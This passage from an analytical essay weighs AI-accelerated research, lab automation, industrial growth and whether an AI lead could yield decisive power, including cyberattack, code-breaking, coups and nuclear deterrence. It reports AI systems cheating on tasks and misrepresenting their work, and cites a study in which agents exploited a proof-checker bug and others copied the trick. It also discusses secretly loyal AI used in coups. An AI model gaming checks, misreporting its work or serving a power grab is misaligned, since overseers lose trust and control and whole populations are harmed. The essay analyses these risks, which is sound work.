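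| Chan and colleagues, debugging | Tried to solve debugging problems from OpenAI's research | Experienced researchers can solve them in hours or days | GPT-6 failed some of them |
| Cunningham and colleagues, optimisation | Worked on optimisation problems | People had 8 to 40 hours | The models generally did better |

The AIs did best when people had already set the goal and the scoring method. On the safety problem, people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Developers of large models complain about this same problem with small tests.

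It is less clear how well AI can choose what to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies with differing results. Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI's research ideas earned high ratings compared with human ones, while Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses in both the taste and execution of AI research. A highly rated idea can also fail when tested.

Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in real research. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, and showed various Claude models only what had happened up to that point. Another Claude, which knew how the session ended, preferred the model's next step to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. The comparison favours the models, since Anthropic chose moments when the human had done badly. The increase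 between models is better evidence than the percentages themselves, because every model faced the same moments.

An intelligence explosion would need improvements that work in the largest models, and none of these tests shows AI finding such an improvement on its own. Chan and colleagues add that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In a laboratory where AIs built on one another's findings, false reports could send later work in the wrong direction.

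### What researchers and forecasters expect

Most surveys of researchers predate this evidence. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Most thought there was a roughly even or better chance of an intelligence explosion, in which technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at every task. But the average of their quick answers is a poor guide to timing, because it depended heavily on how the question was worded. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be better and cheaper at every occupation by 2116, although the two should mean nearly the same thing.

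Field and colleagues asked fewer people but recorded their reasons. Of their 25 interviewees in 2025, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven researchers mentioned computing power as a limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One of them, a PhD student, argued that nobody can recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, so AI would have little to learn from. Seventeen interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research skills for their own use, which is consistent with Anthropic having unreleased models.

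Most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated research, and some said they had spent years watching objections turn out to be wrong. Academics more often pointed to obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. One company researcher proposed watching for an AI that could do tasks that take a person 40 hours, which he thought might be five doublings in task length away. By April 2026, METR had measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of its tests.

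Forecasters, too, have tended to expect less than has happened. In August 2025, experts in a METR study gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with good records on other questions gave 8%. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic is well above what Greenblatt expected, though it concerns a different quantity from the 2025 forecasts. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

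According to Mowshowitz, METR's November 2026 report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He writes that a naive extrapolation from it puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away. The report is good evidence that the self-improvement loop exists. But the extrapolation also requires the loop to keep getting stronger, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, changed his forecast in the same month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He begins with METR's report on Anthropic and the two companies' own figures. His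 forecast and the extrapolation that Mowshowitz describes are not fully independent, since both rely on signs of acceleration at very few companies.

Patel also cites progress in mathematics. In 2024, AI could barely solve problems from school competitions, and two years later it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that these systems prove things well but have shown very little ability to ask important questions or open up new fields. Patel thinks this matters less for AI research, where companies want methods that work and care little about theory. He expects AI to find many improvements there by persisting and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, much as it has in mathematics. As an example, he cites a researcher's argument that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from existing ideas.

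The comparison with mathematics leaves out how much harder it can be to check results in AI research. A computer can easily check a formal proof, whereas a new training method may look good in small tests and fail in a large run that costs millions of dollars. Anthropic's agents ran into a version of this problem when their answer to the AI safety question did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Patel could reply that one such setback means little, given how badly AI was doing at mathematics in 2024.

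## Does superhuman research on computers carry over to the physical world?

An AI that is superhuman at AI research might still be poor at curing diseases or designing aircraft engines. Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from work on computers, where a program can test an idea and score the result within minutes or days. An ASI would have to outperform large groups of experts in virtually every domain, and in most domains no program can score the results. Chan and colleagues say that AI could be superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general. They add that even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because it would still have to wait for experiments, regulators and supplies of specialised materials.

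### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Better algorithms improve both, but only the narrow capabilities help produce the next improvement. The self-improvement loop can therefore speed up even if AI gets hardly any better at running a factory.

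To work out whether broad capabilities would speed up too, Cunningham and colleagues add one term to their condition for acceleration. Let F be the percentage by which the output of AI research rises when software becomes 1% more efficient, counting every feedback loop. Software accelerates if F is above 1. Let S be the percentage change in how strongly efficiency improves broad capabilities, again for each 1% gain in efficiency. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

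F + S > 1

Suppose F is 1.3, so software progress accelerates. If the link to broad capabilities weakens by 0.4% for every 1% gain in efficiency, S is −0.4 and the sum is 0.9. Growth in broad capabilities then slows even though software improves faster and faster. In a more extreme case, the first doubling of efficiency makes AI 10% more useful in the rest of the economy, the next doubling adds 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then stay below 22%, however good the software became.

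A lack of data could weaken the link between superhuman research on computers and progress in the physical world. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so larger models might be enough to surpass human researchers at improving algorithms, but not at work for which few examples exist. Cunningham and colleagues, who draw this distinction, admit that it is too neat. Mathematics and much of programming are also easy to check, so they would probably accelerate along with AI research, and some of the gains might spread to tasks that are harder to check.

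Language models have so far tended to improve at many subjects at once, because one large training run teaches all of them. This is a good reason to expect some progress in computer research to carry over to other subjects. But Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often use automatically scored practice tasks, have begun to use more computing power than the general stage. If that continues, companies will put most of their effort into the abilities that are easiest to score.

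### The evaluation problem

An AI can learn from its attempts only if it can find out which ones succeeded. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Nobody yet knows how to make the tests a company would need to keep improving an AI beyond the human level. These tests would have to cover intelligence in general, give frequent numerical scores and still work when the AI is better than any human grader.

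Weak tests do more harm when good ideas are rare. Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 changes to its own design, of which 100 would help. A test that approves 90% of the helpful changes and 5% of the unhelpful ones lets through 90 helpful changes and 495 unhelpful ones. Proposing ten times as many changes would only multiply both numbers by ten. If the test instead approved one in 10,000 unhelpful changes, only about one would get through with the 90 helpful ones. Programs that check mathematical proofs are nearly that reliable, but small experiments on new training methods are more like the 5% test.

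AIs also find flaws in their tests, even in mathematics, where checking is easier than in almost any other field. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating.

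One remedy is to have AIs write the tests, for instance by rewarding one AI for setting problems that another can only just solve. Companies could also judge an AI by whether it makes real scientific discoveries. Discoveries are much harder to fake, but they are infrequent, so the AI would get little feedback and get it late.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss their co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis of an "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn from concepts that humans have already formed, such as force and gravity. A model trained on just as much text, but limited to what people knew before Newton, would probably not have worked out general relativity. If AI cannot form new concepts from raw observations, it may need a long series of experiments to acquire them, as humans did. The thought experiment illustrates how much models depend on their training data, but nobody has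 run it at full scale. Even if no single AI could get past the barrier, Genewein and colleagues think a large enough group of them might still amount to an ASI.

### A proof, a protein and a drug

Three of AI's best-known scientific successes differ greatly in how much they depended on the physical world. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude had found the proof with Alpöge's guidance. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

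AI shortened the search for a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years, and software did most of the checking. The AI did not have to choose the question, and Alpöge steered the approach until near the end. Like AI's earlier results in mathematics, the proof needed no laboratory, so it gives little evidence of how quickly AI could work in one.

Measuring one protein's structure in the laboratory can take months or years, while Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can often predict it within minutes. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over roughly half a century. Its developers also had an unusually good test. Every two years, the organisers of the CASP competition ask teams to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers.

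AlphaFold depended on decades of measurements of protein structures, and AI did not shorten that work. Researchers also can't tell from a protein's shape alone whether a drug that binds to it will help a patient. For many questions in medicine, such as how a new molecule will affect a whole organ over several years, no comparable data exist, and an AI that needed them would have to wait for someone to collect them.

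Rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, shows how long testing can take after AI has helped design a drug. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule, and had a candidate in 2021 after about 18 months. According to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the first patient in the Phase 3 trial received a dose on 9 September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. On that schedule, testing will have taken about nine years. Even if a future AI could do the design work in an afternoon, the project would still take about nine years instead of about ten and a half.

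AI could help more by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better predictions doubled the success rate, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, although each would take as long as before. Amodei's hope for much shorter trials depends on extremely effective drugs, and the results for rentosertib don't yet show that AI can design one.

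### Laboratories run by AI

AI can also take over some of the laboratory work. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory in Boston. GPT-5's task was to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells, which is done by adding DNA and other chemicals to the contents of broken-up bacteria. In each round, GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, and a program rejected any that the laboratory could not make. Robots prepared the rest in tiny wells, left them for about 20 hours and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each mixture contained. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch.

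The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months, and the cost of a gram of protein fell to $422. The previous best, $698, came from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Jewett told Scientific American that the new result was "a pretty big deal". OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a higher total of more than 36,000 mixtures and warns that the system has worked on only one protein so far.

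It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. People prepared and loaded the chemicals, corrected solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately, and improved the DNA and the bacterial extract halfway through. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but that was also the first round with the improved ingredients, internet access and a paper describing the Stanford team's method.

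The experiment also ran into a version of the evaluation problem. The robots used small wells that hold little oxygen, whereas the record low cost came from larger tubes that people tested by hand. Of the six best mixtures that Smith and colleagues list, the cheapest in tubes produced the least protein in the wells. If the laboratory had chosen mixtures only by their yield in the wells, it might have discarded its best result.

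If the laboratory could have run every mixture in a round at the same time, the six 20-hour waits for reactions would have totaled five days, less than 3% of the six months. More robots and better preparation could have removed much of the remaining time. This supports Amodei's view that many delays in biology are avoidable, at least for chemical reactions that finish within a day.

*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDNA, a system that plans and runs its own experiments. Several AI agents search the literature, choose chemicals, write code for the instruments and suggest changes when a result is disappointing. When the team asked for a better way to build DNA one letter at a time, AutoDNA raised the success rate of each step from 93% to about 98%, similar to the best that human experts had reported.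 Because errors compound, this would raise the share of 100-letter strands that are complete from less than one in a thousand to about one in eight. AutoDNA also cut the search from almost 24 hours to under seven by testing several procedures side by side.

*AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) reports that AutoDNA carried out 11,382 instrument operations to store data in DNA and read the data back without an error. People still had to refill supplies and maintain the machines. *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026.

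How fast such laboratories learn depends heavily on what they study. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, an American system that makes light-emitting crystals in tiny moving droplets. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, using each result to adjust the next recipe. At one experiment every six minutes, a laboratory could run 7,200 in a row in 30 days. If each reaction took 20 hours, it could run only 36 in a row, however many it ran side by side. Extra robots would therefore help an ASI more when it could plan many useful experiments in advance than when each experiment depended on the one before.

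AI can also generate hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot built to find drugs, according to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026). The upgraded system searched about 60,000 recorded relationships in yeast biology and produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The team then chose hypotheses about five of the amino acids to test, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. The experiments led to real but modest discoveries, including some little-studied effects. For example, a compound called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid.

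Fast experiments are less useful if scientists can't trust the results. The A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials day and night, works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). In 2023 its team published a paper reporting dozens of new materials, but the paper needed a correction after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The lab also still needs people to fix faults. When a rack jams at night, the lab stops and alerts a graduate student.

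*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, points out that a measurement shows whether something happened, not whether the AI was right about why. An AI that was right for the wrong reason might fail when it applied its idea elsewhere. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that these laboratories can run the full cycle from idea to experiment and back only within narrow limits set by experts, and that none is a general scientist that can work unattended. That is a fair description of present systems, but most of the work people still do in them is loading, repairing and checking, and better robots could take over much of it.

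### Factories that build factories

Better robots, like chips and power stations, have to be built, which can take years. TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024. Power can take longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. Robots are also scarce. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, and factories installed about 540,000 that year. At that rate the number would take almost nine years to double, even if none wore out. Most of these robots are arms that repeat a few movements.

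Many of these delays come from permits, shortages of money and ordinary caution. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre for 100,000 AI chips in 122 days by using an empty factory and mobile gas turbines. But it bought the chips and turbines ready-made, so other companies had already done the slow work of manufacturing them.

Forethought argues that AI could eventually speed up that work as well, in an industrial explosion where AI-directed robots build factories that make more robots, which then build more factories. Today, a country that keeps adding machines soon runs short of people to operate them, and it takes about two decades to raise and train a worker. If robots could do all the manual work and AI all the planning, factories could produce new workers as well as new machines.

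A simple calculation shows how fast such an economy might grow. If nothing else is in short supply, then

growth rate = share of output invested × (yearly output ÷ value of robots, machines and buildings) − share that wears out each year

Suppose an economy's robots, machines and buildings are worth three years' output, half of all output goes into making more of them, and 5% wear out each year. The economy would then grow by about 12% a year and double in a little over six years, compared with about 23 years for the world economy today. If AI designed robots, machines and buildings so productive that they were worth only one year's output, growth would rise to 45% a year and the doubling time would fall below two years. Growth would be explosive only if AI kept finding such improvements, so that each doubling took less time than the last.

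Growing from 4.7 million robots to a billion takes almost eight doublings. That would take nearly 50 years at six years per doubling, about eight years at one year per doubling, and two years at three months per doubling. The early doublings would probably be slow, because people would still do most of the building. One missing part could also delay everything else. The most advanced chips depend on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make, and a robot economy would have to buy those machines or learn to build them.

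These doubling times affect how likely a single winner is. If industry doubled every year, an actor with a three-month lead would again have only about 19% more industry than its rival. An actor with a much larger lead in software would therefore need years to build a comparable lead in factories, unless the software also made industry double much faster.

Living things are an exception because they already copy themselves. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. Slow factories would therefore delay some defences more than the attacks they are meant to stop.

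### Limits that no intelligence escapes

An ASI would still face some obstacles even with excellent laboratories and factories. Genewein and colleagues list several, including the limits of measurement, computation, logic and physics.

As Amodei argues, even an ASI could not predict chaotic systems, such as the weather, far in advance. But controlling a system often takes less foresight than predicting it. A cyclist cannot predict every gust of wind but can stay upright by reacting to each one. An ASI with better sensors and faster reactions might steer many systems whose distant future it could not predict.

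Other problems require too much computation. If a computer has to try every combination of n yes-or-no choices, it needs 2ⁿ steps, and a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more choices in the same time. Probably no machine will ever play provably perfect chess, because there are too many possible games, but ordinary chess programs beat every human. Trying every route through 85,900 points would be hopeless, but in 2006 mathematicians used cleverer methods to find the shortest one and prove it was the shortest.

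Results about hard problems usually concern exact answers or the worst case, so they do not rule out very good approximations. Genewein and colleagues add that often the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it and run it. We therefore cannot determine from theory alone whether an ASI could simulate a human brain or cure ageing. The limits of logic do not settle the question either. No general method can decide whether every computer program will eventually stop, but people still write useful programs, and this limit would not prevent an ASI from writing better ones.

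Physical law limits how fast any system can think, but the limit is far above what the human brain achieves. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is known as Landauer's limit. An ideal computer running on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, could erase roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A common rough estimate is that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Even if each operation required erasing a thousand bits, the ideal computer could perform about 7,000 times as many operations as the brain on the same power. A one-gigawatt data centre uses 50 million times as much power as a brain. Signals also travel along nerves at little more than 100 metres a second, while light travels at 300,000 kilometres a second.

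More operations do not automatically mean more intelligence, so we can't infer from these figures how capable an ASI could become. But they do show that physics does not limit intelligence to near the human level. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on a modest amount of food, and neither constraint applies to a data centre. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AIs working together.

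## Does a lead in AI become power over rivals?

The owner of an ASI could dominate the world only if its rivals had nothing comparable and no other way to protect themselves. The leading developers are currently close in capability. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Google was closer to the top than it had been since February (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record.

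### How far ahead the leaders are

Leads over everyone else are larger, but still short. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far each one lags by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

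*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put the general lag at 4.4 months in September. It also estimated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Raschka's longer record gives little reason to expect that, since Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024 and Ergo was 175 days behind at its release in December 2026.

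These figures compare only public models. By October, Anthropic had trained three models that outsiders could not use, so its lead over the public was longer than the figures show. Its lead over OpenAI may not have been longer, since OpenAI also has unreleased models.

Advances spread even when developers don't publish them. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, but a leader can prevent this by keeping its best model for internal use. Stealing a model's weights is quicker. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier open model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A thief who got hold of a closed model of that size could in an afternoon erase a lead that took years of private work to build. Staff who leave also take knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by December 2026 Anthropic's best public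 model outscored OpenAI's.

A thief would still need computers to run the model. Mozilla's set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips, and running millions of copies takes far more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If both countries had the same model, the United States could run roughly seven times as many copies, though the American computers belong to several competing companies.

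A lead of three months could matter much more if AI sped up the leader's research before anyone else's. Suppose a company is three months ahead at today's pace. It then runs at ten times that pace for three months, while its rival continues as before. The leader makes 30 months' worth of progress and the rival makes three:

lead = 3 + 30 − 3 = 30 months of today's progress

It would be like putting today's models up against those of mid-2024.

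Whether the lead then grows or shrinks depends on how fast each side progresses. If the rival also reaches ten times today's pace, the lead stays at 30 months of progress, but the rival needs only three months to reach the leader's current position. If the leader has reached twenty times today's pace by then, its lead grows by ten months of progress every month. If the leader runs into a limit and falls back to today's pace, a rival at the tenfold pace catches up in a little over three months. A rival could also close the gap almost immediately by stealing the leader's model.

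So Bostrom's comparison between the lag and the length of the takeoff still applies, but only to the question of who has the better AI. The 30 months are months of AI progress, whereas Kokotajlo's historical cases involved a thirty-year lead in ships, aircraft and guns that armies already had.

### Routes to dominance

Pimpale proposes a practical test of a decisive advantage: an actor must be able and willing to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. This test is demanding because the actor must keep suppressing its rivals even after a successful attack.

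Cyber operations need the least new equipment. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network that specialists had hardened against attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while an older model always failed. The stronger of the two typically needed about 15 hours and $168. But the network was small, nobody was defending it, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test does not show that AI could evade a capable security team.

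To dominate another country this way, an attacker would need to gain access to most of its important systems at once and keep it while the victims disconnected machines and restored backups. Russian hackers disabled a satellite network used by the Ukrainian army about an hour before Russia invaded in February 2022, but Ukraine had replacement terminals within days and kept fighting. An ASI might do far better, but the defenders could also use AI, though theirs would be useless if the ASI was far enough ahead.

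Code-breaking might give the leader a more lasting advantage. On 2 December 2026, three American agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. The agencies said this was not "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Experts interviewed by Geller saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). The National Security Agency nevertheless told operators of sensitive government systems to upgrade faster and to isolate anything they could not fix immediately (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

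Defenders had time to respond because the companies told them. A company or state that wanted to dominate would have kept quiet and read its rivals' messages for as long as it could. It could also have decrypted messages it had collected years earlier, which no upgrade can protect. Reading rivals' messages would be a great advantage in any conflict, though probably not a decisive one. Britain read many of Germany's secret messages during the Second World War but still needed large armies and powerful allies to win.

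New weapons take longer because somebody has to make them. Pimpale expects an early ASI to start with weapons that people already foresee, such as drone swarms, because they are easier to develop than stranger ones. H. G. Wells foresaw atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about thirty years before they existed. A design for a better drone is of little use without factories, fuel, spare parts and trained forces. Ukraine produced about two million drones in 2024, and they did not end the war. A new weapon may also fail the first time it is used in battle.

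Rivals can photograph weapons factories and test flights from space, then copy the weapon, work on a defence or threaten war. An actor could avoid this by hiding its weapons, and a company would have to hide them from its own government too. But Pimpale points out that a secret weapon cannot frighten anyone into giving way, so its owner has to use it to gain anything, which makes hidden arsenals more dangerous than displayed ones. Biological weapons need less industry, but they are better suited to destruction than to control, because a disease could spread back to the attacker's own people.

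An actor might instead outgrow everyone else. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output and doubles its economy every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. After about five years, it would produce 90% of the total. If it grew by 30% a year, this would take about fourteen years. Either growth rate would require enormous numbers of robots, factories and power stations. Building them would take time, which would give other countries a chance to copy the technology or refuse to sell materials and parts.

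Matan Chorev, who directs research on global risks at the think tank RAND, expects AI leaders to find dominance harder to achieve than they hoped, partly because they will still depend on others for resources and markets. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, he also predicts that emerging powers will fall further behind, since none of them has all the chips, money, talent and energy needed for leading AI. The leader might then be able to dictate to most countries but not to its strongest rival. Even a vast economic lead does not guarantee that another country will obey. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

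Taking over a state from within might be easier. Chan and colleagues warn that people with secret or privileged access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers, and that automating important state functions would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. An army of machines built to obey one man, for example, would not refuse his orders. Human cooperation has often mattered. In August 1991, elite Soviet units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

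*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors for a coup: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that survive into later versions, and small groups with exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. The plotters would need AI inside the army, the police or the government, and enough control over it to override the law. Possible defences include independent checks for hidden loyalties, rules that make military AI refuse illegal orders, and equal access for several branches of government.

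A coup needs a much smaller lead in AI than conquering foreign powers does, because the plotters would use the state's own weapons. A company that could never defeat the American army might gain control of it by supplying its software. But the new rulers would still face every other country, including those with nuclear weapons.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, meaning that a country can still retaliate after a surprise attack and do enough damage that nobody gains by attacking it. Pimpale lists several ways this could fail. An attacker could kill the leaders who would give the order, destroy the weapons before launch, or stop them in flight. It could also shelter its people or not care about their deaths. An AI acting for itself might not care about human deaths, although it would presumably care about its data centres and power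 supply.

A very high success rate against each weapon is not enough to destroy them all. Suppose a country has 200 warheads, each with the same independent chance of getting through.

| Destroyed before launch | Survivors stopped in flight | Warheads expected to arrive | Chance that none arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 20 | Almost zero |
| 99% | None | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.2 | 82% |
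| 99.9% | 90% | 0.02 | 98% |

An attacker that could destroy 99% of the warheads would still lose two cities on average. If it also had defences that stopped nine out of ten surviving warheads, it would have an 18% risk of losing at least one city. In reality, the warheads' chances of surviving are linked. Each submarine carries dozens of warheads, so missing one submarine could be a disaster for the attacker, and a flaw in one kind of sensor could cause it to miss a whole fleet.

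AI could help at every stage, by searching satellite images for missiles on trucks, picking out a submarine's sound from the noise of the sea, guiding interceptors and breaking into the networks that carry launch orders. Much of this is pattern recognition, which an ASI should be very good at. But it can only recognise a pattern in data that some sensor has collected, and radio waves and light don't travel far through seawater. If one underwater sensor could hear a quiet submarine from 10 kilometres away, it would cover about 314 square kilometres. Watching a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would take about 32,000 of them. Better analysis might increase the range and greatly reduce that number, but the attacker would still have to build the sensors and place them without anybody noticing.

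Submarines can become vulnerable. For years during the Cold War, the US Navy used microphones on the seabed to track many Soviet missile submarines. The Soviet Union learnt how easily the Americans could follow its submarines, partly from John Walker, a spy in the US Navy. It built quieter ones and kept more of them close to home, where its own forces could protect them.

A country that feared an AI-guided attack could respond in similar ways, with quieter submarines, decoys and missiles that move more often. New submarines take years to build, so they would be too late in a takeoff lasting months. Cheaper measures could be ready sooner, but some are very dangerous. A government could order its forces to launch as soon as they detected an attack, or let local commanders launch if they lost contact with the capital. Either policy would make a disarming strike less likely to succeed, but would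 also make an accidental war more likely. In November 2024, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but this does not stop either country from using AI to hunt for the other's submarines. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) calls the agreement modest but useful as a basis for further talks.

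An ASI might find a way to defeat nuclear deterrence that nobody has thought of. But the attacker would have to succeed against all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, without a full rehearsal, and before its lead disappeared. It would also have to deal with the other nuclear states, or be confident that they would not intervene. These difficulties are the strongest reason to doubt that even a large lead in AI would quickly become power over the whole world.

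### The American monopoly of 1945–49

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This is the nearest historical case to a decisive strategic advantage, though the monopoly was less decisive than it sounds. The Americans had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, with only about thirty aircraft modified to carry them. In May 1949, an official American study estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but concluded that this alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender.

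The atomic monopoly did not even give the United States its way in smaller disputes. Stalin rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and in June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. The Americans and British supplied the city by air for almost a year rather than start a war. The Soviet Union could have overrun much of Western Europe in reply to an atomic attack, so it could deter the United States to some extent without a bomb of its own.

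American leaders also had moral and political reasons not to attack. By the time Eisenhower became president in 1953, the United States had enough bombs to attempt the preventive war that some officers wanted. According to Pimpale, Eisenhower objected that there "aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

The Americans also overestimated their lead. In July 1949, the CIA thought that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the following month. A government with an ASI might likewise not know whether its rivals were three months or three weeks behind.

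The inventor of a new weapon can have a monopoly on it but too few copies to win. AI could be different because software can be copied much faster than bombs can be built, although the same isn't true of any machines it controls. Eisenhower's restraint is only weak evidence that an ASI's owner would hold back, because an ASI might be able to disarm a rival without mass killing. The shortage of bombs is stronger evidence for a different point, that a breakthrough takes time to become power.

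### Attacking before the leader wins

A state that expects to lose everything if its rival builds ASI first has a reason to attack while it still can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this incentive, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with mutual assured destruction. According to the theory, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage should therefore deter states from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

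Sabotage could erase a lead by delaying the project, without destroying it. In the earlier example, a three-month halt would eliminate the leader's 30-month lead if its rival progressed at ten times today's pace during that time. But the rival would have to know when to act. Unlike a nuclear attack, a software-driven intelligence explosion could be hard to notice, because the data centres might look much the same from outside as before. A leader that kept copies of its models in many places would also recover faster.

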